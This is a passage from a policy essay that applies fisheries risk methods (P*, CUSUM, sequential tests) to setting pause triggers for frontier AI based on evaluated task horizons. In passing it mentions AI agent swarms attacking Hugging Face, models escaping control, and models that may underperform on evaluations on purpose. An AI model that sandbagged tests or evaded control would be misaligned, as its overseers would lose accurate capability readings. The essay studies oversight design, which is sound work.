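This formula is the same as the one for the AI trigger, except that it uses natural logarithms instead of doublings. When σ is 0.36, a P* of 0.40 reduces the catch by 9%. The council chose a P* of 0.45 for its best-studied stocks, which reduces the catch by 4%.

These probabilities are far higher than 1/21. A P* of 0.40 implies that overfishing is only 1.5 times as bad as needless caution, and it would put the AI trigger at 28 hours. Fishery managers can accept this much risk because they can lower the next year's catch if they were wrong, and an overfished stock can often recover. Needless caution also reduces the catch. Even so, US law forbids a P* above 0.5, as Privitera-Johnson and Punt (2019) explain in *Leveraging scientific uncertainty in fisheries management for estimating among-assessment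 variation*. That limit would rule out the lower-bound convention in a US fishery, because the convention accepts a probability of 97.5%.

AI testers could copy the way Ralston and colleagues estimated σ. Ralston's group compared 81 assessments of 17 fish stocks, made by different teams over the years. The error estimated within a single assessment averaged 18%, about half the 37% variation between repeated assessments of the same stock, and even 37% was a lower bound on the error. Fifteen assessments of Pacific whiting put its 1985 spawning biomass at anywhere from 1.2 to 5.9 million tonnes. When Privitera-Johnson and Punt projected the overfishing limit instead of the biomass, σ rose to between 0.44 and 0.56, depending on their assumptions.

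METR's published interval resembles the error from a single assessment. If the spread between independent evaluations of the same model were also twice the reported error, σ would be 1.4 and the trigger in the running example would fall to 6.3 hours. Nobody has a record of repeated AI evaluations comparable to the 81 fish assessments.

The Pacific council also sets lower catch limits for stocks with weaker data, by doubling σ when the data are moderate and quadrupling it when they are poor. Otherwise, a poorly studied stock could look more certain than a well-studied one, because its model assumes fixed values for more quantities, and the calculated error omits the uncertainty in those values. *Accounting for increased uncertainty in setting precautionary harvest limits from past assessments* (2019), a paper in the council's records, extends the idea to ageing assessments. The permitted catch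 falls from 95.6% of the overfishing limit to 89% by the tenth year.

The Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council decides what probability of overfishing is acceptable, and its scientific committee combines that number with its own estimate of the uncertainty (MAFMC, 2015), so neither group can quietly adjust the whole margin. An AI trigger could work the same way, with independent testers estimating σ and a public body choosing the accepted probability. This would fit the views of the 166 experts questioned for the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), who generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that thresholds should account for uncertainty.

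*The effects of life history strategy and uncertainty on a probability-based approach* warns that the choice of P* does not reveal all the risks of a rule. Limiting the probability of crossing a threshold doesn't account for how far past it one might go, which is the same weakness as assuming constant costs. *Implementing the precautionary approach into fisheries management* found in simulations that the most effective rule combined P* with a minimum stock size as a second safeguard.

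### When the danger level itself is uncertain

So far the danger level has been set at exactly 32 hours. In practice nobody knows the horizon at which an AI system becomes able to cause a catastrophe, and it may differ between hacking and research. Fisheries managers have a similar problem because they can only estimate the sustainable rate of fishing. Jiao, Reid and Nudds (2010), in *Consideration of uncertainty in the design and use of harvest control rules*, argue that ignoring this uncertainty undermines a rule meant as a precaution. For walleye in Lake Erie, they calculated joint probabilities for the fishing rate and its limit, then looked for the rate that left an agreed chance of exceeding the limit, 30% in their example.

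The same can be done for the AI trigger. If the danger level has a standard deviation of τ doublings around 32 hours, and that error is independent of the error in the test, then

trigger = D − z√(σ² + τ²).

Suppose τ is 2 doublings, so the developer in the example is 95% sure that the danger level lies between about 2 and 480 hours. The combined standard deviation is then 2.12 doublings, the margin grows to 3.5 doublings, and the trigger falls to about 2.8 hours. Models passed that point in 2025, so the developer should already have paused. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max measured 3 hours 28 minutes that November when METR excluded its faulty tasks.

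Even perfect testing would raise the trigger only from 2.8 to 3.2 hours, because nearly all the uncertainty is about the danger level. Halving that uncertainty to one doubling would raise the trigger to 7.8 hours, an increase equal to about six months of progress. On these assumptions, finding out what a 30-hour model could do to a power grid would help far more than timing its tasks more precisely.

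A trigger as low as 2.8 hours should make a developer reconsider τ. Models have passed 2.8 hours without a catastrophe, which is some evidence against the lowest danger levels in the range. This evidence is limited because a model can be dangerous for some time before anyone misuses it or it escapes control.

### Stop, or slow down?

The mathematician Olle Häggström reaches the same conclusion with an analogy instead of arithmetic. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) imagines driving at 90 km/h in thick fog, somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He likens the proposal from Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slowing to 50 km/h, which he says does not avert the danger: "You need to stop the car!" He later changed the 50 to 85, when Anthropic offered to wait 14 days before using each new leading model to improve its successors. If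 six more generations remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, those waits add 84 days.

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) describes a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. By the cost-ratio rule, the jump makes sense only if the fatal crash would be no worse than a delay of about eight hours.

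The fog argument is right that slowing down does not by itself make it safer to cover the same distance. If each doubling took eight months instead of four, the developer would take longer to reach 2.8 hours, but the chance of being past the danger level there would still be 1 in 21. Slower progress reduces the risk only if people use the extra time to find out where the danger level is or to put safeguards in place before reaching it.

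*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) claims that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, but that today's models are capable enough to do so. He also argues that the probability of disaster is not fixed, because it depends on how carefully developers build and test models.

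*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects stopping altogether, calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes that safe development is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The two men mostly agree about how close the danger might be. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. They reach different conclusions because they expect different things from extra time and from other developers.

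Slowing down may suffice if a year or two of alignment research is enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that very low risk requires many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei's case depends heavily on his confidence that safe development is possible, and neither essay supports that confidence with a measurement.

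A pause prevents less harm if a rival builds the dangerous model anyway. If a pause by one developer would avert only a quarter of the harm from a miss, the effective cost ratio falls from 20 to 5, and the trigger with an uncertain danger level rises from 2.8 to 7.7 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had already passed that level in February 2026, when it measured about 12 hours. On these numbers, the point about rivals weakens the case for a pause but does not defeat it. To defeat it, Amodei would need the stronger claim that a needless pause could itself lead to catastrophe, for example by handing the lead to an authoritarian state. If a needless pause were as bad as a miss, the cost ratio would be 1 and the margin would disappear.

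Häggström rejects this kind of bargaining. He holds that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do. A developer that accepts this principle does not need to estimate how its rivals would respond, but it still has to judge whether it is on track to destroy the world.

### Deriving the threshold from a limit on risk

Working backwards from the harm can reduce the uncertainty about a danger level. Other industries state directly how much risk they will tolerate. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a plant's yearly risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

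Koessler and colleagues take these examples as models for AI. They argue that a company that has written down an acceptable risk will find it harder to rationalize a larger one later. A common limit would also help the company spend its safety budget consistently across dangers and let it replace a safeguard with a better one without rewriting the limit. But they also warn that risk estimates are unreliable and that a strict limit could reward companies for producing low ones. They conclude that a limit on risk should inform the choice of capability threshold but not determine it.

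A developer can also set the margin using a limit on risk instead of the cost ratio. Suppose the developer will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe from a training run, and that a model past the danger level would have a 1% chance of causing one, while a model below it never would. The chance that the model is past the danger level can then be at most 1%. With σ at 0.7 and the danger level back at exactly 32 hours, the trigger is about 10 hours.

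The 1% is a guess. At 10% the trigger would be 7.1 hours, and at 0.1% it would be 17 hours. Two people who disagreed a hundredfold about the risk would therefore pause about five months apart. This supports using rough risk estimates to help choose a trigger, even though they are much too imprecise to be the trigger themselves.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, tried to make such estimates for cyberattacks. They began with companies' safety frameworks, which mostly state their limits in words rather than numbers. Google's limit, for example, is enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Magic's framework is more specific. One of its tests is whether a malicious actor as skilled as a talented computer science undergraduate would have a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure,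 given three months and $1 million of computing. Meta starts from outcomes, such as a fully automated break-in at a well-protected company, and works back to the abilities they require. Jackson and colleagues found that the industry's thresholds were generally poorly grounded in specific threats.

The proposed remedy is a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which each variable's probability depends on the ones leading into it. For phishing, which uses fraudulent messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money, the variables include how convincing the text is, how well it targets the victim, how many messages an attacker can send and how good the defences are. Test results, expert judgement and crime data can inform the probabilities, and new evidence about one variable updates the rest.

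Suppose 10% of phishing messages get past a company's filters and 5% of those fool the recipient, so one message in 200 succeeds. If a new AI model doubles both rates, one in 50 succeeds, which is four times as many, although neither change looks dramatic alone. An analyst could then set the danger level at the test score that corresponds to the largest increase in successful attacks society will accept, and better filters would raise that level.

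Jackson and colleagues stop before this last step and propose no single threshold. Phishing is also an easier case than most, since attacks are common enough to count. No such record exists for the loss of control over an AI system, so a network's probabilities would come mostly from expert judgement. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues generally agreed that thresholds need a justification but did not agree on what kind.

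## Repeated testing while capability rises

A trigger of 14.2 hours suits a developer that tests a model once and gets the result immediately. In practice, developers test repeatedly while capability rises, and each test takes time. The delay is a reason to lower the trigger, but repeated testing makes a needless pause from random error more likely.

### How far capability rises between results

Suppose testers in the running example start a test every three months and need one month to finish it. If they start on 1 January, they report on 1 February and again on 1 May. Until the May report, the developer relies on a measurement of the model as it was on 1 January. By then, capability can have grown for four months, which is one doubling. In the worst case, a model crosses the danger level just after the January test begins and nobody knows until May.

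To allow for this, the trigger has to fall by one doubling, from 14.2 to about 7.1 hours. In general,

trigger = D − zσ − (interval + test duration) / doubling time,

where D is the danger level in doublings and zσ is the margin for a single test.

| Interval between tests | Time to finish a test | Possible growth before the next result | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 month | 1.75 doublings | 4.2 hours |
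| 3 months | 1 month | 1 doubling | 7.1 hours |
| 1 month | 1 month | 0.5 doublings | 10 hours |
| 1 month | 1 week | 0.31 doublings | 11.5 hours |

A developer could object that the worst case is rare. If the crossing is equally likely at any time between tests, the average delay is 2.5 months, and a trigger that allows only for this average would be 9.2 hours. The pace of progress matters about as much. With quarterly tests, the trigger would be 9.6 hours if capability doubled every seven months and 5.7 hours if it doubled every three. These figures assume smooth growth, but a sudden jump could use up the whole allowance in a week.

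### How false alarms accumulate

If each of 12 tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. The calculation applies to three years of quarterly tests only if the chance stays at 5% throughout, but it would change as capability rose. The calculation applies more directly to a developer that tests one model for 12 separate dangers.

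Early tests are unlikely to cause a pause, but the chance grows as capability rises. Suppose test errors are independent and one test falls exactly when true capability reaches the trigger. The chance that an earlier test has already caused a pause is 16% with quarterly tests and 64% with monthly tests. Monthly testing lets the developer raise the trigger by half a doubling, but the developer loses part of that gain because more frequent tests tend to cause a pause earlier.

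### Errors that every test shares

These sums assume independent errors, but errors from a single task suite are correlated. If the correlation between the errors of any two tests is ρ, the average of n tests has variance

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With σ at 0.7 doublings, averaging 12 independent tests would reduce the standard deviation to 0.2. With a correlation of 0.8, it would fall only to 0.63, and no number of further tests could bring it below 0.626. (The correlation is assumed for illustration.)

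Shared errors also make a false alarm less likely. With 12 tests that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one falls from 46% to 16% when the errors have a correlation of 0.8, and to 5% when the tests share all their error. But shared errors also make misses more persistent. If a suite measures every model one doubling too low, the rule will fire four months late no matter how often the developer tests.

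### Waiting for more evidence

The simplest protection against false alarms is to require two readings in a row above the trigger. If errors are independent and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, this rule reduces the chance of a false pause over 12 tests from 46% to about 2.6%. But the second reading comes three months later, and the trigger would have to fall from 7.1 to 4.2 hours just to allow for capability growth in that time. If both readings share all their error, waiting for the second adds three months of delay without providing any new information.

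The statistician Abraham Wald devised a more economical method in the 1940s, the sequential probability ratio test. Testers compare two hypotheses, such as a true horizon of 16 hours and one of 32, and after each reading they calculate how much better one explains the data than the other. They stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. With normal errors, a reading of m adds

(μ₁ − μ₀)(m − (μ₀ + μ₁)/2) / σ²

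to a running total, where μ₀ and μ₁ are the lower and higher hypotheses in doublings. The developer pauses when the total reaches ln((1 − β)/α) and clears the model when it falls to ln(β/(1 − α)). Here α is the accepted chance of a false alarm and β the accepted chance of a miss.

If both chances are 5%, the limits are 2.94 and −2.94. A reading of 32 hours adds 1.02, so three of them lead to a pause, while a single reading of 64 hours is enough. A model that is really at 32 hours would need three or four readings on average, compared with six in a fixed-length test. A developer that worries more about misses than false alarms can set unequal limits. With α at 20% and β at 1%, the developer pauses at 1.6 but clears the model only at −4.4, which takes five readings of 16 hours.

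In 2024, METR advised evaluators whose 95% interval contained the threshold to either treat the model as above the threshold or rerun all the tasks until the interval lay below it, correcting for the option to stop early. Without that correction, a developer that stops at the first favourable result will sometimes clear a dangerous model by luck. Rerunning the same tasks also does not reduce the error from the choice of tasks, so the interval could shrink around the wrong value.

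Wald's test assumes that capability stays the same while the readings come in. This is true when testers run one finished model on several independent task sets within a month, but not when they test successive models each quarter. A 4-hour reading from a year ago would subtract 5.1 from the total, and cancelling it would take five 32-hour readings.

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, discards such old evidence. After each reading the testers calculate

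new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + m − k),

where k is a reference level, and the developer pauses when the sum passes a limit h. Low readings can never push the sum below zero, so a long safe history does not delay the alarm. If k is 22.6 hours and h is one doubling, readings of 28, 32 and 30 hours raise the sum to 0.3, 0.8 and 1.2. The developer pauses after the third reading, although none of them exceeded 32 hours.

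CUSUM works best when testers measure often relative to how fast capability grows. With weekly tests, capability rises by only 0.06 doublings between readings, and adding up several readings filters out a lot of noise. With quarterly tests, it rises by 0.75 doublings between readings, and CUSUM reacts too slowly. Error-free readings of 22.6, 38 and 64 hours would bring the sum to 0, 0.75 and 2.25, so the pause would come a full doubling past the danger level. The developer would have to set k much lower.

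Testers could also apply CUSUM to the gap between each score and a forecast, which would detect an acceleration. Suppose they forecast a doubling every four months, but each doubling takes three. Quarterly scores would then exceed the forecast by 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 doublings. Even after subtracting an allowance of 0.1 from each gap, the sum would pass one doubling at the third test. A constant error in the suite would cancel out if the forecast came from earlier scores on the same tasks. This makes the method a better use of a single suite than repeated comparisons with a fixed level, although it gives no warning of danger that arrives when forecast.

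### Separate levels for pausing and resuming

If the developer pauses above 7.1 hours and resumes below it, noise alone can switch the pause on and off. A model whose true horizon is exactly 7.1 hours would be equally likely to score above or below the threshold at every retest. Thermostats avoid this problem by turning the heating on at one temperature and off at another. Similarly, the developer might pause at 7.1 hours and resume only after a reading below 3.6 hours, one doubling lower.

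Setting a lower level for resuming training than for pausing it matters most when a developer can keep retesting. A paused model with a true horizon of 14.2 hours has a 7.7% chance of measuring below 7.1 hours in any one test. If any reading below 7.1 hours allows training to resume, the chance of getting at least one such reading in 12 independent monthly retests is 62%. With the lower level for resuming, the chance that at least one retest allows training to resume is about 2.5%.

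Retesting at the lower level makes false alarms last longer. A model with a true horizon of 5 hours would pass a retest 76% of the time at the original level but only 24% of the time at the lower one, so the developer would wait about four months on average instead of a little over one. The longer wait may be acceptable at a cost ratio of 20 to 1, but it is a reason to spend the pause developing better tests instead of repeating the old one.

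Pausing doesn't make a model less capable, so a lower score during a pause must come from noise or a change in the test. It is therefore reasonable to require a different kind of evidence for resuming. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, after the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that its upcoming model Astra might have dangerous hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. The company first wanted smaller runs and evaluations to check its safeguards and provide more evidence that its models behave as intended, a condition that a low capability score would not have met.

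### Two-stage triggers

Under a two-stage trigger, the result of a cheap, sensitive test determines whether to run a better one, and only the second test can trigger the costly action. For example, Magic committed to using ordinary benchmark scores to decide when to run evaluations for dangerous capabilities.

METR described an early version of the idea in 2024. It advised developers to set very cautious thresholds because its tests for dangerous autonomy were still very uncertain and developers could feasibly pause to gather more information. Once a model reached a threshold, the right response would often be to pause or delay and develop more thorough tests, instead of adding protections against a danger that might not exist. METR thought a model with a horizon under one hour, as scored by an older method, was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm, even if scaled up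 a further fourfold. It also noted that developers who wrote the better tests after a model reached the threshold would be under pressure to make them easy to pass.

In the running example, suppose the cheap test has a standard deviation of 0.7 doublings and the better one 0.35, with independent errors, and the developer stops training while the better test runs. With quarterly testing, the triggers are 7.1 hours for the cheap test and 10.7 for the better one. A model with a true horizon of 7 hours would fail the cheap test about half the time but fail both about 2% of the time, so most false alarms would only delay training by a month.

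However, a dangerous model goes undetected if either test clears it. A model at 16 hours could reach 32 before the next result, so the rule should stop it. The cheap test alone would miss it 4.8% of the time, but the pair would miss it 9.3% of the time. Lowering the cheap test's trigger to 5.2 hours reduces the pair's miss rate to 5.7%, but sends more harmless models to the better test. The cheap test should therefore have a lower trigger than it would if used alone. The two tests also need different tasks, because a shared flaw could make both clear the same model.

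OpenAI's handling of Astra is a recent case in which the early result led to protection as well as more testing. In August 2026 the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the higher of two danger levels in its safety framework. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not classified the model as Critical and was still evaluating it. But OpenAI paused any work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and planned to ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model before release. This is safer than METR's version if the better test takes a long time, because the precautions taken after the early alarm reduce the risk in the meantime.

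Anthropic adopted a simpler early trigger when its main one became hard to apply. In February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming more difficult and subjective. It had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future leading model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Comparing two models is easier than measuring either against an absolute level because any error common to both measurements cancels out.

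A two-stage rule also has to specify what happens if the better test is inconclusive. When OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents raises one of the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A capability rule could likewise keep the pause in place until the better test clears the model. If training continued by default, a developer could avoid a pause by never finishing the test.

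### Gaps in the tests

Every remedy so far assumes that the tests can detect a dangerous model at all. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) examines what happens when tests detect some levels of danger much better than others. The paper is theoretical and uses illustrative numbers, not data from real evaluations.

The model makes four main assumptions.

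- A single scale can rank dangers by severity.
- At each level u on that scale, tests have a detection rate r(u), which describes how readily they reveal a model that has reached it.
- An AI model always fails tests for dangers beyond its true level, so false alarms never happen.
- The evaluators' estimate is the most severe danger that any test detects.

If the true level is Y, the chance that the estimate is no higher than y is

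exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to Y.

The integral adds up the detection rate over every level between y and the true level. If testers cover that range well, they are unlikely to underestimate the danger by much. If the rate is a constant k, the average underestimate soon settles at 1/k. The integral does not grow over a stretch with no tests, so the estimate falls further behind as the AI model advances through it.

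Bova and colleagues measure danger on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5, and danger rises by one unit per time step. They compare two sets of tests, one with four times the detection rate of the other. When the tests detect that danger has crossed the threshold, the stronger set does so 0.5 steps late on average and the weaker set 1.5 steps late. If a unit were one doubling in the running example, these lags would be two and six months. The weaker set never detects the crossing a little under 10% of the time.

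The results get much worse when the detection rate falls at high severity. If it drops to 0.1 beyond level 6, the weaker set misses the crossing about 40% of the time and the stronger set about 10%. If the threshold itself lies beyond the drop, both sets miss it more than 80% of the time. Concentrating all the tests beyond level 6 doesn't solve the problem, because it adds about one time step to the lag and the evaluators see almost nothing of the approach to the threshold.

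The fall in detection rates is an assumption of the model, so these results cannot show that real tests get worse as dangers become more severe. But there are good reasons to expect this, since competition leaves less time to build hard tests and capable AI models may underperform on purpose. In one simulation, companies cut spending on new tests as competition grows. The estimate of the danger is accurate at first, then suddenly falls behind near the threshold, when people may already believe they understand the risk. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a limited budget between tests near current capabilities and tests for more severe dangers.

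The model's most serious limitation for setting triggers is that it leaves out false alarms. Its estimate is the highest level that any test has detected, so a single false alarm would raise it permanently, and adding tests would make that more likely. The paper acknowledges that false positives are plausible in practice and that real evaluations do not reveal their detection rates. The model cannot supply a value for a trigger, but it does identify a problem to look for, which is a gap in the tests around the danger level. METR's January 2026 suite had such a gap in the running example, because it had no task longer than 30 hours.

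### When to test

Developers can schedule tests by the calendar, by the growth in computing power, or by events such as the start of a new stage of development. Faster progress affects these schedules differently.

When tests follow a calendar schedule, capability grows more between them if progress speeds up. If capability began to double every two months, the four-month allowance in the running example would have to cover two doublings instead of one, and the trigger would fall to 3.6 hours.

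A testing schedule based on computing power adjusts automatically, at least in part, to the pace of progress. Developers usually measure effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with gains in algorithmic efficiency. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) illustrates a doubling in the rate of progress with a hypothetical baseline in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that rate, a test at every doubling of effective compute would come about every 3.8 months. If the rate of progress doubled, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year and the tests would come about every 1.9 months.

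This schedule's weakness is that models can improve without much additional training. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* cites this as a reason to test more often, because advances in reasoning let the company improve models "sometimes without major new training runs". A better software set-up could also raise a model's capability without any training compute. OpenAI responded by automating more of its tests and, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports, supplementing them with in-depth reviews. Automation makes frequent testing practical, but it may also mean less effort goes into finding out what a model can do with better prompting and tools.

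Anthropic's experience shows how a short interval can lower the quality of tests. Its original policy required tests every three months. In 2024 it finished one round three days late because its teams were improving their elicitation, and it then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. In the running example, this change would lower the trigger from 7.1 to 4.2 hours if the tests were equally good. To keep the trigger at 7.1 hours, the better tests would have to reduce σ from 0.7 to about 0.25 doublings or remove an equivalent bias, about three-quarters of a doubling. An elicitation gap of that size is quite possible, so the longer interval could have been reasonable, but nobody published the measurements needed to determine whether it was.

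The compute-based part of the policy required Anthropic to leave a buffer for a sixfold increase in scale, but the same review found that its tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish this. Anthropic admitted that its techniques could not confidently predict the effect of such an increase, so it had used observations and rough predictions. It judged the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale.

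Anthropic's current policy sets an interval for reports instead of tests. Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months, with information no more than 30 days old at publication. Just before the next report, the published information could be seven months old, or 1.75 doublings in the running example. The policy shortens this delay by requiring a separate analysis when the company releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The 30 days begin only when Anthropic makes that determination, so outsiders still depend on how soon it assesses the model.

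OpenAI now ties reviews to stages of development. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needs one safety review to move from research to employee use and another before public release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, September 2026) goes further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any leading-edge reinforcement learning run. Such reviews are harder to ignore because they come when a decision is due. But a stage can last for months, and a model may become much more capable during it.

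The safest schedule would require a test after a set number of months, a set increase in effective compute, or a new stage, whichever comes first. This costs more, but a large developer could probably afford it. METR designed its 2024 tests to take under a month and cost less than $2 million, so ten rounds a year would cost up to $20 million. Time may be a tighter constraint than money. If effective compute doubles faster than testers can finish a round, the developer must run several rounds at once or stop training until the testers catch up.

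## Estimation error and implementation error compared

An AI developer can make both estimation errors and implementation errors, as happens in fisheries. Fishery managers often misjudge how many fish are in the sea, which is an estimation error. Fleets then catch more or less than the quota, which is an implementation error.

*The Eloquent Shrug* (Rosenberg and Restrepo, 1993) distinguishes at least five types of uncertainty in fisheries. The right-hand column below extends this list to AI.

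| Type | In a fishery | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Surveys and catch reports are inaccurate | Scores contain noise and reflect faulty tasks |
| Process error | The number of young fish varies from year to year | Capability rises unevenly |
| Model error | The equations describing the stock are wrong | The assumed relation between scores and capability is wrong |
| Estimation error | The estimate of the stock is wrong, for any of the reasons above | The estimate of capability is wrong |
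| Implementation error | The actual catch differs from the intended one | Staff pause late, in part or not at all |

Rosenberg and Restrepo simulated stocks resembling Northwest Atlantic cod over 15 years and compared the true stocks with managers' estimates of them. In overfished stocks, managers sometimes overestimated the number of young fish by as much as 60%. Managers with 20 years of fairly accurate data were much better at detecting a dangerous decline than those with 10 years of poorer data. The simulations did not include implementation error.

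### A fishery with three uncertainties

Sethi, Costello and colleagues (2004), in *Fishery Management Under Multiple Uncertainty*, combined errors in growth, measurement and implementation in one model. Their measurement error is the gap between the true stock and the single reading managers rely on, so it corresponds to estimation error in an AI trigger rule. Each year,

- stock = growth shock × G(fish left last year),
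- reading = measurement shock × stock,
- catch = the smaller of the stock and (implementation shock × quota).

The growth function is G(s) = s + s(1 − s/100), on a scale where an unfished sea supports 100 units of fish. The three shocks are independent and average 1. Each varies by up to 10% either way when uncertainty is low and by up to 50% when it is high.

Without uncertainty, the best policy is to leave 47.5 units in the sea every year and catch the rest. At that size, one more fish left in the sea gains 5% in value by next year, which equals the model's discount rate. Economists call this a constant-escapement rule, after the fish that escape the nets. It works like a fixed threshold because the target does not depend on the reading. In 1979 the economist William Reed showed that the rule remains the best policy when only growth is uncertain.

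Sethi and colleagues searched for the best quota for every possible reading, counting both this year's catch and the expected value of later ones. They compared the resulting policy with the best constant-escapement rule. The table gives the value of the fishery over 50 years and, in brackets, the chance that the stock dies out in that time.

| Uncertainty | Best policy | Best constant-escapement rule |
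|---|---|---|
| None | 506 (0%) | 506 (0%) |
| All three low | 502 (0%) | 502 (0%) |
| High in growth only | 502 (0%) | 500 (0%) |
| High in implementation only | 490 (0%) | 490 (0%) |
| High in measurement only | 439 (0%) | 417 (2%) |
| All three high | 433 (0%) | 306 (57%) |

A fixed rule earns almost as much as the best policy when managers know the size of the stock, even if the fleet catches 50% more than they ordered. When all three uncertainties are high, the best policy earns 42% more than the fixed rule and removes the risk of extinction.

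The best constant-escapement rule under high uncertainty already includes a large margin, leaving 69 units instead of 47.5. Sethi and colleagues also tried leaving 75, as two biologists had recommended, but the chance of extinction fell only to 43%, and the value fell slightly, to 299. A wider margin therefore could not make up for a rule that did not account for how unreliable the readings were.

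A short calculation shows how the errors combine. Suppose managers aim to leave 69 units and each error can reach 50%.

- If only implementation is inaccurate, the fleet could not catch every fish unless the stock exceeded 207 units, and in the model it never exceeds 150.
- If only the reading is inaccurate, the fleet could catch every fish once the stock reached 138.
- If both are inaccurate, a stock of 83 is enough.

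A stock of 83 is ordinary, since 69 units grow to about 90 in an average year. Two errors that are each fairly harmless can therefore destroy the fishery when they occur together.

A very high reading is probably an overestimate, so treating every extra fish in it as real leads to extinction. The best policy avoids this by leaving more fish when the reading is high. With high uncertainty, it closes the fishery when the reading is below about a third of the natural maximum, and above that point it leaves 30 to 40% of each further unit measured. The constant-escapement rule leaves none of those extra units.

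At low readings, however, the best policy is less cautious than the fixed one. With accurate readings, managers should close the fishery whenever they measure fewer than 47.5 units. With inaccurate readings, a measurement of 45 might come from a stock well above 47.5, and the possible catch justifies a small quota. Estimation error therefore makes the best response more gradual, which is one argument for graded responses in AI. Growth and implementation errors hardly change the shape of the best response.

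These results generously assume that managers know how large each type of error tends to be, and that neither they nor the fishermen behave strategically. Sethi and colleagues also had no sound data behind the 50% figure for implementation error, whereas earlier work had used a similar figure for stock surveys. But the modeled managers ignore all past readings, so real managers could do better than the best policy in the table.

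### Before the decision and after it

Estimation error exists before anyone decides whether to pause, so the developer can reduce it by gathering more evidence. Suppose a model scores 20 hours on a test, while a forecast from independent evidence gives 10. If both estimates have a standard deviation of 0.7 doublings, the combined estimate is 14.1 hours with a standard deviation of about 0.5 doublings. The chance that the model is past the 32-hour danger level falls from 17% on the test alone to under 1%, and the developer can keep training. The benefit would be much smaller if the forecast came from earlier scores on the same tasks.

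Implementation error occurs after the decision, so better tests cannot remove it. The developer can allow for it by setting a lower trigger, or reduce it through enforcement such as automatic shutdowns and outside inspectors.

A developer can also measure implementation error afterwards far more easily than estimation error. Computer logs record when a training run stopped and how much other work continued, but they don't record the model's true capability. After several pauses, a developer could estimate how late the next pause is likely to start, much as fishery managers can compare landings with quotas.

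In one special case the distinction makes no difference to the trigger. If the developer decides only once, has no information except the score, and both errors are normal and independent, then

trigger = D − b − z√(σ² + ω²).

This rule adds two terms to the rule for a single test. Here b is the average growth in capability between the order and the end of the danger, and ω is the standard deviation of that growth. If b is zero and ω is 0.5 doublings, the trigger in the running example falls from 14.2 to 11.8 hours. Adding 0.5 doublings of independent estimation error instead would lower it by the same amount.

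The equivalence ends once the developer has other information. With a forecast whose standard deviation is φ, the best estimate is

w × score + (1 − w) × forecast, where w = φ² / (φ² + σ²).

A larger estimation error reduces w, so each extra doubling in the score should change the developer's mind less. Implementation error affects how early the developer should act, but it does not appear in w and so does not affect how much to trust the test. This is essentially why only inaccurate readings changed the shape of the best fishing policy.

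### How a pause can fall short

A pause can start late, cover too little of the work or end early. Suppose the developer needs six months to build safeguards once the pause begins, and capability must stay below the danger level until they are ready. The growth to allow for, in doublings, is

b = (d + f × L + (1 − f) × r) / T,

where d is the delay in months before the pause starts, f the fraction of normal progress that continues during it, L the intended length, r the number of months by which it ends early, and T the doubling time.

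In the running example, suppose the pause starts two months late. During the pause, staff keep improving prompts, tools and smaller models, so capability continues to rise at a quarter of the normal pace. The delay adds 0.5 doublings and the continuing research adds 0.375, for a total of 0.875.

| How the pause falls short | Added growth | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | 0 | 14.2 hours |
| Research continues at a quarter of the normal pace | 0.375 doublings | 11.0 hours |
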